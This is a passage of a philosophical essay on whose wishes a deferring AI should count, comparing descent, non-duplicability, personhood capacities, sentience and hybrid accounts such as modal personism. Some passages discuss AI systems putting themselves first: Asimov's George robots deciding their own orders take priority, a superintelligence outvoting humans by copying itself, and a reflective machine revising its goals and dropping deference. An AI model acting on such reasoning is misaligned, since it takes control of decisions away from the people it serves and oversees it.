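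Mostaque also says that every account of who counts ultimately rests on a commitment nobody can prove, and that his own is the one people can keep without it turning against them. Anyone who asks why her own kind should count is speaking a human language to people she expects to answer, so she already relies on the membership she questions. The reply resembles Bernard Williams's question about which side one is on. An awkward consequence is that a machine that asked the same question in English, and expected an answer, would be doing the same thing. Mostaque admits that the reply only unsettles a critic who claims to stand outside every lineage.

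### Where the line starts and stops

All known life on Earth shares ancestors, so a rule that counted everything sharing an ancestor with us would include oak trees. The descent criterion therefore needs a first generation of humans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Nature* describes *Homo sapiens* as the group that split from the rest of the hominins, the branch of the tree of life that also contains our extinct relatives. Such a split takes many generations, and our ancestors went on having children with Neanderthals long after the two groups had separated. No mother in this line of descent belonged to a different species from her child, so Mostaque's idea of a first man without parents is closer to Genesis than to evolution.

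The designers of an AI could avoid questions about prehistory by starting the line of descent on the day they switched the system on. Everyone alive that day would be a founder, and their later-born descendants would also count. This is workable, but descent only determines who counts after the founders, so the designers would need another rule to identify the founders themselves. The species criterion is the obvious choice.

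The choice between species and descent also has no effect unless the AI keeps adding newcomers to its list. Yudkowsky's version of CEV extrapolates from the people who exist today, so later generations would have a say only if those people's extrapolated wishes gave them one.

The criterion as stated sets no point at which descendants stop counting as human. A cancer that arose in one dog several thousand years ago survives as a parasite that passes between dogs when they mate. Its cells descend from that dog without a break, and nobody thinks they are dogs. The cells that laboratories grow from Henrietta Lacks's tumour descend from her in much the same way. Requiring two parents in each generation would exclude both, but it would also exclude a cloned child, whom Mostaque firmly counts as human. A better rule would require each generation to consist of whole organisms, a condition taken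 from the species criterion.

Counting by descent would include any organism descended from humans, even one that had evolved to have no mind, as some cave fish have evolved to have no eyes. Including mindless descendants would do little harm, since they would have no wishes for the AI to heed. Descendants with very strange minds would be more troubling, because they might want a world in which nobody else could live, and they might outnumber everyone else. The rule could exclude descendants once the branches can no longer interbreed, which restores the species criterion, or once they no longer have the abilities of a person, which adds a test of capacity. Without some such limit, people today would be promising a say to beings who might have less in common with them than chimpanzees do.

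Mixed ancestry raises a similar problem. If one human ancestor is enough, a being with a single human great-grandparent would qualify, and so would all its descendants. If the rule requires a larger share, someone has to choose the fraction, which would be a dial in Mostaque's sense and an uncomfortable reminder of the laws that classified Americans by their fractions of African ancestry. Mostaque's refusal to count percentages avoids this but leaves the case to someone's judgement about which lines a community protects.

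### The bar on duplication

Mostaque adds a condition that has no obvious connection with ancestry. He argues that there can be only one of each person. If someone copied a human being, the copy would be a different person, and the original's life would continue without branching. But an AI model can run twice from the same file, and then there is no answer to which is the original. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's idea that someone remains the same person over time only if her life doesn't branch. He therefore groups uploads with machines.

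The contrast is less clear than it looks. Two running copies of a program also have separate histories once they start, and each could call the other a different individual. If a copy of a woman would be somebody new, it is hard to see why a copy of a machine mind would not be. The obvious difference is that engineers can copy software but not yet people. Mostaque writes that "where copying is possible the person has already been lost". Read strictly, this implies that everyone would lose their personhood once engineers learned to copy people, even though nothing about anyone's body, mind or ancestry would have changed.

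Some human lives already branch. Identical twins come from one fertilized egg that splits, usually within the first two weeks. Mostaque bases a member's worth partly on "this conception", but twins share a conception. He could reply that neither twin existed until the split, but then the conception is not the unrepeatable thing he is looking for.

Whether something can be duplicated is therefore a second criterion, and it can give the opposite answer to descent. A woman who could be scanned and copied would still have human parents, while a machine built from hardware that nobody could reproduce would have no human ancestor. Mostaque's own example, from the television series *Battlestar Galactica*, counts against him. The robots in the story come in many identical copies and wake in new bodies when they die, until the destruction of a ship makes their deaths final without changing their ancestry.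 He takes this as the moment when they become persons, and writes that a thing is a person "when, and because, there can be only one of it".

He has a practical reason to worry about copying. If each copy of an AI had a vote, ten million copies could outvote the human electorate, and an AI that added up everyone's wishes would face the same problem. A rule about counting might deal with this. The AI could give all the copies of one mind a single share between them, without concluding that a mind has no standing because someone could copy it.

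### Machines as humanity's children

The descent criterion doesn't require descendants to resemble us, which raises the question of why it should require biological descent. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted and welcomed a world dominated by self-improving thinking machines. The publisher's description of his later book *Robot*, on AbeBooks, quotes him as saying that machines will grow from us, learn our skills and share our goals and values, so we can see them as "children of our minds". Brad Leithauser's *New Yorker* review, *No Loyalty to DNA* (1989), treats *Mind Children* as a request to redraw the tree of life from the roots.

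Moravec was forecasting who would inherit the world, not proposing whose wishes an AI must follow, but his idea complicates a rule based on descent. Human beings pass on languages, skills and beliefs as well as genes. In passages collected from the book, Moravec observes that our genes usually survive in our relatives, while too much of what a mind has learned dies with it. A machine that carried on a woman's knowledge and projects might preserve more of what she cared about than a distant cousin who shared some of her DNA. If the Martian colonists count as her descendants despite having nothing in common with her, a defender of Moravec can ask why the machine does not.

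Mostaque doesn't mention Moravec, but he answers a modern form of the idea. Developers train AI models on an enormous record of human speech, law, science and confession, so a model can seem more like something humanity raised than something its makers built. Mostaque accepts that training lies somewhere between making and raising, but he denies that this affects whose line the model belongs to, because deriving from a people is different from descending from them. A dictionary derives from the people whose words it records, but it is not their child. Training likewise gives a model information without making it kin. He says adoption is no counterexample, since an adopted child already belonged to the human line before other people took over her care.

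This is a real distinction, and it gives the descent criterion a clear answer about present AI models, none of which had parents. But the examples support the criterion less than they seem to. Maps and dictionaries have no wishes, so nobody would consider giving them a say whatever their origin. Adoption can also be used against the criterion. In most legal systems an adopted daughter becomes a full member of her new family and inherits like any other child, so families already treat upbringing as enough to create kinship. Mostaque can reply that she had to be human first, but that doesn't explain why biological descent should make someone eligible, which was the question.

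A designer has a more practical reason to reject Moravec's version of descent. A superintelligence trained on human writing would itself be one of humanity's mind children. If its wishes counted among humanity's, it could comply with the rule partly by doing what it wanted, and if it made enough copies of itself, it might be able to comply just by doing what it wanted. Mostaque makes the related point that people can't safely share membership with a being stronger than all of them together, because nobody could hold it to its promises. Both points apply to the superintelligence, but they are much weaker against a machine of ordinary abilities that lives alongside people under the same superintelligence. To deny that machine a say, Mostaque would have to rely on its ancestry alone.

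## Counting those with the capacities of a person

*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes Emma, an imaginary AI system with a mind much like an ordinary adult's. She lives under laws and economic rules she had no part in making. She can't vote, own property or sign a contract of her own accord, and OpenMind, the company that built her, keeps her from developing political views in case they anger some of its customers. A superintelligence that followed the descent criterion would ignore her because she has no human ancestors. The capacity criterion would give her a say because it gives standing to any being with the mental abilities of a person.

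Defenders of this view start from the principle that anyone who treats two beings differently should be able to point to a relevant difference between them. Emma can fairly ask why an AI should consult her human neighbour and not her. It would be a good reason if she couldn't follow the question, but the fact that her grandmother wasn't human doesn't explain why her view shouldn't count.

Another argument is that an AI that defers to a group acts on a mandate, and only those with certain abilities can give one. A surgeon who wants a patient's consent needs her to understand the operation, weigh it against the alternatives and communicate a choice, whatever her ancestry. England's Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires almost the same abilities, plus the ability to remember the information long enough to use it.

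The argument from mandates works well for voting and consent but less well for CEV, where the AI supplies much of the knowledge and reasoning that people lack. Moret points out in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* that no human can work out her own extrapolated volition. If the AI can make up that shortfall for a human, it might make up a larger one for a squirrel. A being would then need only some wishes to start from, which is a much weaker requirement than personhood.

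### What a person is

In the seventeenth century, John Locke gave the classic definition of a person as a thinking being that can "consider itself as itself" at different times and places (quoted in Ward, 2025, *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*). He distinguished being a person from being human. He discussed a traveller's tale about a parrot that could hold a sensible conversation, and thought that anyone who met such a bird would still call it a parrot, however well it reasoned.

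The philosopher Harry Frankfurt held that to be a person is to have second-order volitions, which are preferences about which of one's own desires should move one to act. He compared two addicts who crave the same drug. One hates the craving and wants a different desire to move him, while the other doesn't care which desire does. Frankfurt counted the first as a person and called the second a "wanton", a group in which he also included very young children and all nonhuman animals.

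Daniel Dennett listed six conditions for being a person. A person is rational and self-conscious, uses language, and has beliefs and desires that explain her behaviour. Other people treat her as a person, and she can treat them as persons in return. Dennett thought that human beings only approximate this ideal and that any threshold for counting as a person would be arbitrary.

Michael Tooley and Mary Anne Warren were writing about abortion, so their definitions concern moral status. Using them to decide who has a say takes a further step. Tooley thought a being has a serious right to life only if it has the concept of a self that continues through time and believes it is such a self. Warren's markers of personhood were sentience (the ability to feel), emotion, reason, communication, self-awareness and moral agency.

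Chappell (2011), in *On the very idea of criteria for personhood*, gives counterexamples to these criteria. David Hume, Derek Parfit and most Buddhists don't believe in a continuing self, so Tooley's wording would exclude them. If all of Warren's markers are necessary, Mr Spock from *Star Trek* fails on emotion. Jean-Dominique Bauby, a French journalist whom a stroke left almost completely paralysed, would have failed on communication until he worked out how to signal with one eyelid. Chappell allows that a less strict version might accept any large enough combination of markers, but then someone has to say how many are enough.

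Better wording would not settle every disagreement. Warren lists sentience as a marker, whereas Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that a being with no feelings could have both capacities in Rawls's account, a sense of justice and a conception of the good. Rawls and Warren include moral abilities, but Frankfurt's person could be thoroughly wicked as long as he cared which desires moved him. A designer who required moral agency might therefore exclude psychopaths. Baum sees a case for leaving out people whose values are violently antisocial, but warns that ideas of madness have changed so much over the centuries that designers shouldn't assume today's are correct. Dennett's condition concerns how others treat a being, so a newcomer whom everybody ignored might never qualify.

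### Equal shares or graded ones

People who can reason do not all reason equally well, so a rule based on abilities must specify how to treat differences above the minimum. In *A Theory of Justice*, John Rawls used the idea of a range property, such as being inside a circle. Points inside a circle lie at different distances from its centre, but all are equally inside it. Rawls thought that everyone who has the two moral capacities to at least the minimum degree is likewise equally a person, even though some have a keener sense of justice than others.

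The alternative is a graded rule, which gives more weight to those with more ability. Suppose three people score 60, 80 and 100 on some measure of reasoning, and the pass mark is 50. Each gets a third of the total weight under the threshold rule, but a graded rule proportional to the scores gives them 25%, 33% and 42%. John Stuart Mill proposed in 1861 that educated citizens should have extra votes. Britain had a mild form of this rule until 1948, when Parliament abolished the university constituencies in which graduates could cast a second vote.

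Critics of the threshold rule ask why a difference in reasoning should matter so much just below the threshold and not at all above it. One possible answer comes from medical consent. A surgeon must respect a cleaner's refusal of an operation as fully as a professor's, because both understand enough to refuse and extra understanding doesn't make a refusal more binding. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar add that it would be deeply disrespectful to examine fellow citizens' minds in detail to find out how much they count. A graded rule would require examining everyone this way, presumably more than once, since people's abilities change.

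Whether everyone who counts should have an equal share also depends on why the AI defers. Baum distinguishes a procedural reason, that people should have a say in decisions that affect them, from the hope that a crowd will judge better than one person. The procedural reason supports equal shares. The hope for better judgement is a reason to give good judges more weight, and perhaps to consult only the best ones. A being far above the threshold for personhood could then have more say than everyone else combined.

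### Machines that might pass

A machine with enough ability would have standing under either version. The legal scholar Patrick Hubbard proposed giving an AI legal standing if it has complex skills in interacting with others, is self-conscious and can pursue benefits for a group. He argued that a democracy that denied standing to beings at least as deserving as its citizens would go against its own egalitarian foundations. Baum, who reports Hubbard's conditions, thinks the bar for having one's values counted should if anything be lower, because that doesn't require being able to function in court.

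Ward sets out three conditions that an AI must meet to be a person, without claiming that they are enough:

- **Agency.** The system adapts its behaviour in many different environments to achieve coherent goals, so that it is useful to describe it as having beliefs and aims.
- **Theory of mind.** It has beliefs about what others believe and want, and can use them to communicate in language.
- **Self-awareness.** It knows facts about itself, knows that they apply to it, can learn about itself by introspection, and can reflect on its goals and change them.

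One can know a fact about oneself without knowing that it applies to oneself. An AI might know that systems of a certain type should send their users regular updates, and still send none because it hasn't realized that it is such a system.

When Ward reviewed the evidence in early 2025, it was inconclusive. Language models beat humans on some tests of theory of mind, but their scores could depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. Models trained to make risky choices could describe themselves as risk-takers, although the training data contained no such descriptions. Ward knew of no test of whether a model could reflect on its goals and change them, the ability Frankfurt thought essential.

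The models in that review are now old, but more recent writers have not concluded that AI systems are already persons. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, writing in July 2026, think current AI agents lack the two moral capacities and will probably acquire them only if developers deliberately build them in. In their view, a person keeps commitments and pursues a conception of the good over time, so a model that runs for a few minutes and remembers nothing afterwards is a poor candidate. If a machine did qualify, they would accept it as a full member of the political community, with a vote, but would not simply give it the rights that humans have, because its needs and way of life would be so different. Three years earlier, Lazar had taken the opposite view, preferring to give up Rawls's conception of the person if it counted machines as persons.

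Mossakowski and Grass (2026) set a higher bar in *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem*. They keep Ward's conditions and add independent thought about norms, continuity over time and first-person authority, which means knowing one's own thoughts and feelings without gathering evidence about them. They accept that nobody can check first-person authority from outside, and suggest looking instead at behaviour, such as how an AI handles ethical dilemmas it never met in training. That may be sensible, but in practice the AI would still have to pass a test of behaviour, as it would under Ward's simpler list.

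### Personhood in separate pieces

In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that societies confer for practical reasons and can split up, as already happens with property when someone has the right to use a piece of land but not to sell it. They think it is a mistake to look for the right list of abilities for personhood.

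Leibo and colleagues' main example is a ship. When a ship causes damage and its owner hides behind foreign shell companies, a court can arrest the ship itself and sell it to pay the victims, without anyone having to believe the ship is conscious. An AI system that earned enough to pay for its own servers could outlive its owner and later cause harm. A court might then seize the system's money in the same way. They call one possible arrangement "sanctionability without suffrage", under which an AI could be penalized for damage it causes but could not vote.

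The pragmatic view helps with deference because it shows that a society can make machines liable without making them part of humanity. It helps much less in deciding who should have a say, because it leaves that decision to the community, which must already have members. Leibo and colleagues also borrow the idea of the Roman *peculium*, a fund that masters let their slaves trade with and that limited the masters' liability. It was practical, but it also shows that a society can find it convenient to give people duties and no voice. Mossakowski and Grass object on similar grounds that a developing AI might reach a point where others owe it full moral status, regardless of which arrangement is useful.

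*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) cites a survey of US court decisions that found little support among judges for extending personhood as a useful legal fiction. According to the paper, a consensus is forming that any good reasons for AI personhood are reasons for the full personhood that human beings have.

### Lowering the bar to sentience

Moret would drop the requirement of reasoning. His proposal, Sentientist Coherent Extrapolated Volition, would have the AI fulfil what all sentient beings would agree they want if they had much longer to think in better conditions. The proposal includes every entity with a non-negligible chance of being sentient, which covers nearly all animals and perhaps many future digital minds.

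Moret compares ordinary CEV with versions that extrapolate the wishes of only men, or only the chief executive of the company that builds the AI. Women might do reasonably well under the men-only version if men turned out to be kind on reflection, but few people would want to rely on that. Animals under ordinary CEV depend on human kindness in the same way, and factory farming gives less reason to expect it. He most fears suffering on an astronomical scale, for instance if people spread wildlife to other planets or ran vast simulations full of minds that could suffer. Under his proposal, the victims' wish for it to stop would count as soon as they existed.

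If the AI had to satisfy whoever would exist after it acted, it could create enormous numbers of minds with very simple wishes and satisfy them. Moret therefore has the AI follow the wishes of the beings that exist at each moment, who then decide which new minds to create, knowing that the newcomers will also have a say.

Arbital, which would leave animals out of the base, describes a scenario in which extrapolated animals outvote humans and choose a world where they rule as "God-Emperors" over other, suffering animals. Moret replies that the potential victims would also have a say, and that the wish to avoid terrible suffering is among the strongest a being can have.

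Another of Arbital's reasons is fairness between humans. A woman who cares about animals can use her share of influence to protect them, and the programmers have no obvious reason to favour her over a neighbour who doesn't care. Moret thinks this begs the question, because it assumes that only humans can complain of unfairness. He is right, but his own rule has a serious problem with very large populations. Sebo, in *Insects, AI Systems, and the Future of Legal Personhood*, cites an estimate of about one quintillion living insects, or 120 million for each human. If even a small share passed Moret's test and each had equal weight, humans would have almost no influence over the future.

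Sebo wants insects and some future AI systems to be legal persons, meaning that the law should give them at least minimal protection for their own sakes. He doesn't propose that they help to govern. Protection alone looks like a better remedy for Moret's worry, since designers could tell an AI never to cause or permit mass suffering and wouldn't need to ask what a beetle would want after long reflection. Moret could answer that any such instruction would still depend on what the people who wrote it thought of beetles. He also has doubts about putting his own proposal into practice. An AI built to care about digital minds might create huge numbers of them and then fail to notice that they were suffering, and a campaign to include animals might provoke a backlash that left them worse off.

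Arbital's entry treats artificial people as a more serious problem than animals. It considers the possibility that 90% of humanity, even after extrapolation, would happily own artificial people as slaves. It suggests using the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors to approve or reject the result. If the result were rejected, the AI would extrapolate everyone again, leaving out the parts of people that would ignore others' welfare if given unchecked power. After a second rejection, the AI would shut down safely. The artificial people would have no say at any stage, so their protection would depend on the contributors' decency.

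### Asimov's robots

In 1974 Isaac Asimov published "…That Thou Art Mindful of Him", a short story about robots that have to decide whose orders to follow. Asimov's Three Laws forbid the robots to harm human beings and require them to obey human orders. The robots have so far worked in space, mostly among trained scientists and engineers. Their manufacturer now wants to sell them on Earth, where anyone, including children and criminals, might give them orders. Its director of research builds a robot called George Ten and asks it to learn which human beings it should obey.

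George Ten asks to talk the problem over with George Nine, the previous model. They advise the company to get the public used to robots by selling simple mechanical birds and insects. The company puts the Georges in storage, where they keep talking whenever they have enough power. They agree that a robot should obey an educated, principled and rational person before an ignorant and irrational one, and that skin colour and physical disability are irrelevant. Each recognizes that the other is the most rational and principled individual it knows, and that a metal body is just another physical difference. They conclude that they are human beings in the sense that matters, and that their own orders should come first.

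Most of the Georges' reasoning matches the case for the capacity criterion, but they go further by using a graded rule. If a robot with a score of 10,000 joined the three people who scored 60, 80 and 100, a graded rule would give it about 98% of the say, while a threshold rule would give it a quarter. Under a threshold rule, two robots among eight billion people would have one share each, which would hardly matter unless they could copy themselves. The Georges also judge themselves, and an independent examiner might have disagreed about how principled they were.

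A threshold rule still gives standing to a superintelligence that has the abilities of a person, and a superintelligence would probably have most of them. Ward notes that an AI needs theory of mind to understand and satisfy people's goals, so the abilities that make a machine good at deferring are largely the ones that would qualify it. Its designers might try to build it without its own conception of the good. A machine that wanted only to carry out other people's wishes would arguably fail Rawls's test, and Frankfurt's too if it never asked whether it wanted to be like that. Baum quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who recommends this general approach and says that machines should be "inferior by design". Baum worries that AIs sophisticated enough to merit standing may also be among the most useful. Ward raises the opposite danger, that a machine able to reflect on its goals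 might change them, and it could drop deference.

A simpler solution is to exclude the superintelligence because of its job. A lawyer is as much a person as her client, but she has no share in deciding the client's instructions. A similar rule would stop the superintelligence from counting its own wishes while still letting it count Emma's. The designers would also have to prevent it from building a large number of Emmas who agreed with it. But a lawyer chose her profession, can resign from a case and has a vote of her own. A superintelligence that was a person but could never stop serving or have any say in what it did would be in a worse position than Emma.

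### Recognising people without testing them

Chappell thinks that defining a person by capacities such as rationality gets the order wrong, because children develop these capacities partly by being treated as people. A mother asks her three-day-old baby whether he would like some more milk. When her toddler drops a book in his sister's lap, she tells him how kind he is to share it, and he may learn from this what sharing is. If she waited until her children could reason and reflect before treating them as people, they might never learn to do so. On this view, self-awareness and rationality are part of an ideal that we hope people will live up to, not conditions for counting as a person. Chappell holds that telling someone she isn't rational enough to count is no less arbitrary than telling her she isn't white enough.

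Chappell is writing about moral status, but the point also applies to standing. A superintelligence that checked everyone's self-awareness before listening to them would be insulting as well as dangerous. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar also find such tests insulting. If an AI showed moral competence and independence indistinguishable from ours, they would presume it was our equal without inspecting its inner life.

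Chappell would be slower to do this, because we usually know that someone is a person from knowing what kind of creature she is, having met human beings before. Chappell concedes that we might need something like a list of abilities for aliens, or for a fridge that started talking. AI systems are rather like the fridge. People have little experience of them as a kind, and first impressions are unreliable because companies can design products to trigger the habits we use to recognise one another. A machine could be accepted as a person because it is good company, whatever its other abilities. Leibo and colleagues describe people in romantic relationships with chatbots, for whom the withdrawal of an old model can feel like a death.

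The objection is therefore much stronger for humans than for machines. A designer could respect it by presuming that every human qualifies and examining only unfamiliar kinds of candidates. The Mental Capacity Act similarly presumes that every adult can make her own decisions, but a court can overturn that presumption when the evidence shows that someone lacks capacity. If nothing could overturn the designer's presumption, some humans would have standing because they were human, whatever their abilities.

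## Rules that combine membership with capacity

Superman comes from Krypton, so he isn't a member of *Homo sapiens*. In a lecture described in the Uehiro Centre's *The Moral Significance of Animal Suffering*, the philosopher Shelly Kagan argued that nobody thinks Superman matters less for that. Most people also believe that a human being who will never be able to reason matters more than a pig with a similar mind. A rule based only on species would count Superman for less, while one based only on abilities might count the human for no more than the pig.

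Anyone who wants to keep both beliefs must find something morally important that every human has and ordinary animals lack. McMahan (2008), in *Challenges to Human Equality*, calls this the separation problem and thinks it has no solution. Self-consciousness and reasoning don't qualify, because some humans lack them. Philosophers who disagree with him usually still appeal to those abilities but don't require the individual to have them. Depending on the proposal, it is enough that she could have had them, carries the genes for them, belongs to a kind that normally has them, or can be brought up by people who have them. These proposals are about moral status, so they don't settle whose wishes an AI must heed without a further premise.

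### Those who could have been persons

Kagan calls his view modal personism, where "modal" refers to what is possible. A modal person is someone who is not a person and can no longer become one, but who could have been one. On this view, both persons and modal persons count for more than animals, though for modal persons this may hold only when the animals' minds are not much better than theirs. Suppose a woman was deprived of oxygen at birth and has had roughly the understanding of a dog ever since. She would have become a person if she had had enough oxygen, but an ordinary upbringing could not make a dog a person. On Kagan's view, her pain therefore counts for more than the dog's, even if it feels the same.

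Kagan offered this view partly in answer to Singer's charge of speciesism, though Singer replies in *Why Speciesism is Wrong* that Kagan misunderstood it. Kagan still thinks that animals count for a lot. Sebo (2019), reviewing Kagan's later book, explains that status there comes in degrees and depends on an individual's capacity for well-being, her capacity for agency, what she could still become and what she could have been. One formula multiplies a being's well-being by its status. If an animal had a fifth of a person's status, ten units of its pain would count as two. Kagan uses "standing" only to mean counting morally at all.

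He relies mainly on intuitions about cases and doesn't claim to have fully explained why a lost possibility should matter, but he observes that people reasonably regret a good that nearly happened more than one that was never likely. DeGrazia (2016), in *Modal Personhood and Moral Status*, answers with an example from American football. A kicker who hits the post could have scored, and supporters may regret the miss more than a hopeless attempt, but the team still gets no points. Similarly, we can regret that someone never became a person without concluding that she counts for more. *Pessimism About Motivating Modal Personism* also doubts that anyone will find a reason beyond intuition.

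It is also hard to tell who could have been a person. DeGrazia compares two infants born without cerebral hemispheres, the large upper parts of the brain, one because of a mishap in the womb and the other because of its genes. If nobody could have started life with a different genome, only the first infant could have been a person. The two would then differ in status, although neither is or ever will be conscious. McMahan, in *On 'Modal Personism'*, reports that Kagan doubts whether a small genetic change produces a different individual. If it does, Kagan is inclined to give a human with such a genetic condition no higher status than an animal with a similar mind, so his rule doesn't guarantee a place for every human.

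McMahan's own theory of identity would exclude many more. He thinks each of us is essentially a conscious mind, so a being that never became conscious could not have been one of us. He argues that in most cases of severe cognitive impairment, the brain lost the physical basis for personhood before it became conscious, so these individuals could not have been persons. The theory is controversial, but a designer who adopted Kagan's rule would need some theory of this kind to apply it.

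Newborn babies are a problem too. They are not yet persons in Kagan's sense, and his official definition doesn't count them as modal persons either, because they can still become persons. An infant born without cerebral hemispheres might qualify as a modal person, and McMahan finds it impossible to believe that this infant has a higher status than a healthy one. Kagan mentions that he could widen the definition to include potential persons. McMahan thinks he should, but worries that a late foetus would then seem to matter more than a severely disabled adult with a similar mind, because the foetus is closer to being a person.

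Dogs might also qualify. McMahan imagines a gene therapy that grows new tissue in a dog's brain, making the dog slightly cleverer each month until, after several years, it is a person. DeGrazia argues that once such a treatment existed, any normal dog could have been a person. Kagan could reply that a dog is further from personhood than the woman who was deprived of oxygen, since he allows that it matters how close the possibility is. Even so, treatable dogs would rank above any human whose genes ruled out personhood.

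Modal personism becomes a rule of standing only with the added premise that an AI should heed anyone who could have been a person. CEV offers some precedent for this, because it already asks what people would want under conditions that don't hold. But it asks about people who exist, such as Yudkowsky's Fred, who wants the diamond. An AI that asked what the woman would have wanted had her birth gone well would be consulting somebody who never lived, and it might override what she enjoys now. The rule might also admit a great many programs, since developers can retrain or extend a program more easily than anyone could rebuild a dog's brain, unless retraining replaces a program with a different individual.

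### Those with the genes for moral agency

In *The Basis of Human Moral Status* (2010), S. Matthew Liao proposes that a being has rights if it has the genetic basis for moral agency, meaning the genes for developing the ability to act morally. These genes must be physically present in the organism, active, and working together properly. Liao wants an account that gives all human beings rights without being speciesist, and this rule applies to any species. He presents the genes as sufficient for rights, so an animal without them might have rights on some other ground.

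Someone can have this basis with no prospect of becoming a moral agent. In disorders such as phenylketonuria, a mutation allows an amino acid to build up until it poisons the brain. Babies who start a special diet early enough usually develop normally. Liao infers that the genes for a normal brain were always present and that the poison interfered with their work. An adult who never had the diet would therefore still have rights on this ground, even though she can no longer develop moral agency. The rule also covers embryos, probably most infants born without cerebral hemispheres, and any machine with parts that do the same job as the genes.

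Grau (2010), in *Moral Status, Speciesism, and Liao's Genetic Account*, imagines a couple whose daughter Betsy has a severe intellectual disability caused by radiation. The doctors say the damage merely blocks her genes for moral agency, and her parents, who accept Liao's theory, are relieved. Months later the doctors call to say they mixed up the test results. Betsy is missing one of the relevant genes, so she may not have rights after all. The way she thinks, feels and behaves has not changed since the first diagnosis.

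Liao accepts that a human being could in theory lack the genetic basis for moral agency, though he thinks this would be rare. McMahan says scientists could presumably cause it by deleting genes from an egg and a sperm before fertilization. He finds it hard to believe that a difference in genes could matter so much. On Liao's view, a woman whose genes were blocked would be everyone's equal, but a woman who lacked those genes would not be, even if she understood more than the first woman.

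The rule may also admit too much. Liao discusses a cabbage that has been given the genes for moral agency. If the genes were properly integrated, he says, it might have rights, though it might no longer be a cabbage. Grau then imagines that this cabbage, and a lawnmower with equivalent hardware and software, are damaged and left permanently unable to feel or think. Under the rule, both would apparently outrank a great ape, and the lawnmower would outrank Betsy, who is conscious. Grau concludes that people value the genes only for what they normally produce. In *The Genetic Account of Moral Status* (2012), Liao denies that these objections undermine his theory.

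Rights can protect an embryo even if it has no wishes, but an AI can't follow wishes that don't exist. So a version of Liao's rule for standing would have to require at least some wishes, which would exclude the cabbage, the lawnmower and the early embryo. It would not help Betsy. The AI could instead work out what a being would have wanted if its genes had functioned normally, but that would again mean consulting people who never lived.

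### Those whose kind normally reasons

Carl Cohen, defending experiments on animals in 1986, wrote that disabled people who cannot perform the moral functions natural to human beings still belong to the moral community. "The issue is one of kind," he explained. In *The Species-Norm Account of Moral Status*, Wilson states the underlying rule that a being's moral status depends on the abilities normal for its species, whatever its own abilities. This rule admits every human being, and it would also admit a Kryptonian baby if Kryptonian adults normally reason.

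In T. M. Scanlon's version, we can wrong any being of a kind that can normally hold attitudes for reasons and revise them when the reasons change. Scanlon adds that we should treat severely disabled people according to principles they could not reasonably reject, even if they can never understand a justification. His account is about how to treat people, but it needs less adapting than the others to become a rule of standing, because it already gives weight to what someone could object to. Such a rule would add that the AI must take those objections as input when it decides what to do, and would need a way to find out what they are.

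McMahan (2005), in *Our Fellow Creatures*, calls this the nature-of-the-kind argument and tests it on a case where belonging to a kind harms someone. Suppose the doctrine of original sin is true and all human beings deserve hell unless Jesus saves them. God creates one woman without original sin, and she lives in a society that has never heard of Jesus. If the nature of her kind determined what she deserved, God ought to send her to hell. Most people would expect a just God to judge the woman as an individual. McMahan suspects that the argument seems attractive mainly because people use it to raise someone's status and seldom to lower it.

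McMahan first used the Superchimp, his best-known counterexample, in an argument about misfortune. People commonly judge how well a life is going by what is normal for the species. Martha Nussbaum, for example, writes that the life of a child with a severe mental disability is tragic in a way that a chimpanzee's life is not. In McMahan's *Cognitive Disability, Misfortune, and Justice*, the Superchimp lives for some years with the mind of a ten-year-old child, then suffers brain damage that returns it to the level of an ordinary chimpanzee. It lives contentedly among other chimpanzees. It is doing well by the norm for its species, but McMahan thinks it is plainly in an unfortunate state, just as a child would be after the same loss.

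He then lets the Superchimps breed until they outnumber ordinary chimpanzees. The species norm has risen, so ordinary chimpanzees now fall far below it and count as badly off, although nothing about them has changed. Grau (2015), in *McMahan on Speciesism and Deprivation*, doesn't find this absurd. If most humans became much more intelligent, he says, a child born with today's normal intelligence might be deprived. Grau also allows two comparisons, one with the species norm and one with what the individual could do. The injured Superchimp has lost a great deal compared with what it could do, and a child born with a severe disability is deprived compared with the human norm.

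This is a good reply about misfortune, but the case is harder to answer when the question is moral status. As *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* explains, the uninjured Superchimp seems to deserve the status of a ten-year-old child, but giving it that status can't be justified if full status requires belonging to a species whose members normally reason. Defenders can say that membership is sufficient but not necessary. The Superchimp then qualifies through its own abilities, and what is normal for a species matters only for individuals who lack those abilities.

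The result also depends on who defines the kind. In earlier work, Nussbaum described human nature partly through abilities such as thinking about the future and taking part in ethical conversation, and she accepted that a child of two human parents might not be human. McMahan notes that Martians could have these abilities and that some human beings lack them. So an argument from human nature can exclude the people Cohen and Scanlon wanted to include.

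### Those whom people can bring up

The philosopher Eva Kittay, who disputes McMahan's and Singer's views on disability, argues that a human being counts fully because of relationships to other human beings, as some mother's child and as someone who shares a human form of life. She thinks moral claims come from such ties, so a list of an individual's abilities leaves out much of what matters. Her account is meant to cover every human being who is born.

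McMahan objects that some human beings cannot share the language, activities and hopes that Kittay includes in a form of life, and that if a simpler kind of sharing is enough, many dogs manage it better than these people do. He quotes the philosopher George Pitcher, who wrote a memoir about two dogs he and his partner loved as surrogate children, and mentions guide dogs, which do important work in human society. Grau thinks this misses the point, because a disabled person belongs to a kind that typically shares language and culture, even if she doesn't. That may be what Kittay's supporters mean, but it makes the relationship depend on the kind again.

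Some people also have no relationship that could give them standing. Societies used to shut away people with severe cognitive disabilities in dismal institutions and ignore them. McMahan argues that if people's status came from recognition by others, those people had a lower status then than they would have now, which is plainly unacceptable. A rule of standing with this implication would be at least as bad, because a government could take away someone's say by abandoning her.

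Special relationships give reasons mainly to those who are in them, so a mother has a reason to favour her own child that a stranger lacks. McMahan imagines Martians who meet human beings with severe cognitive disabilities. The fact that these people are human would give the Martians no direct reason to treat them better than animals with similar minds. The Martians would have at most an indirect reason, out of respect for the other humans who cared about them, much as they might spare somebody's pet. A superintelligence would be in a similar position. Its designers could reply that they are human and can write their own loyalties into its rule, as a client can instruct a lawyer to look after her family. This would give disabled people a say only if the designers were loyal to them.

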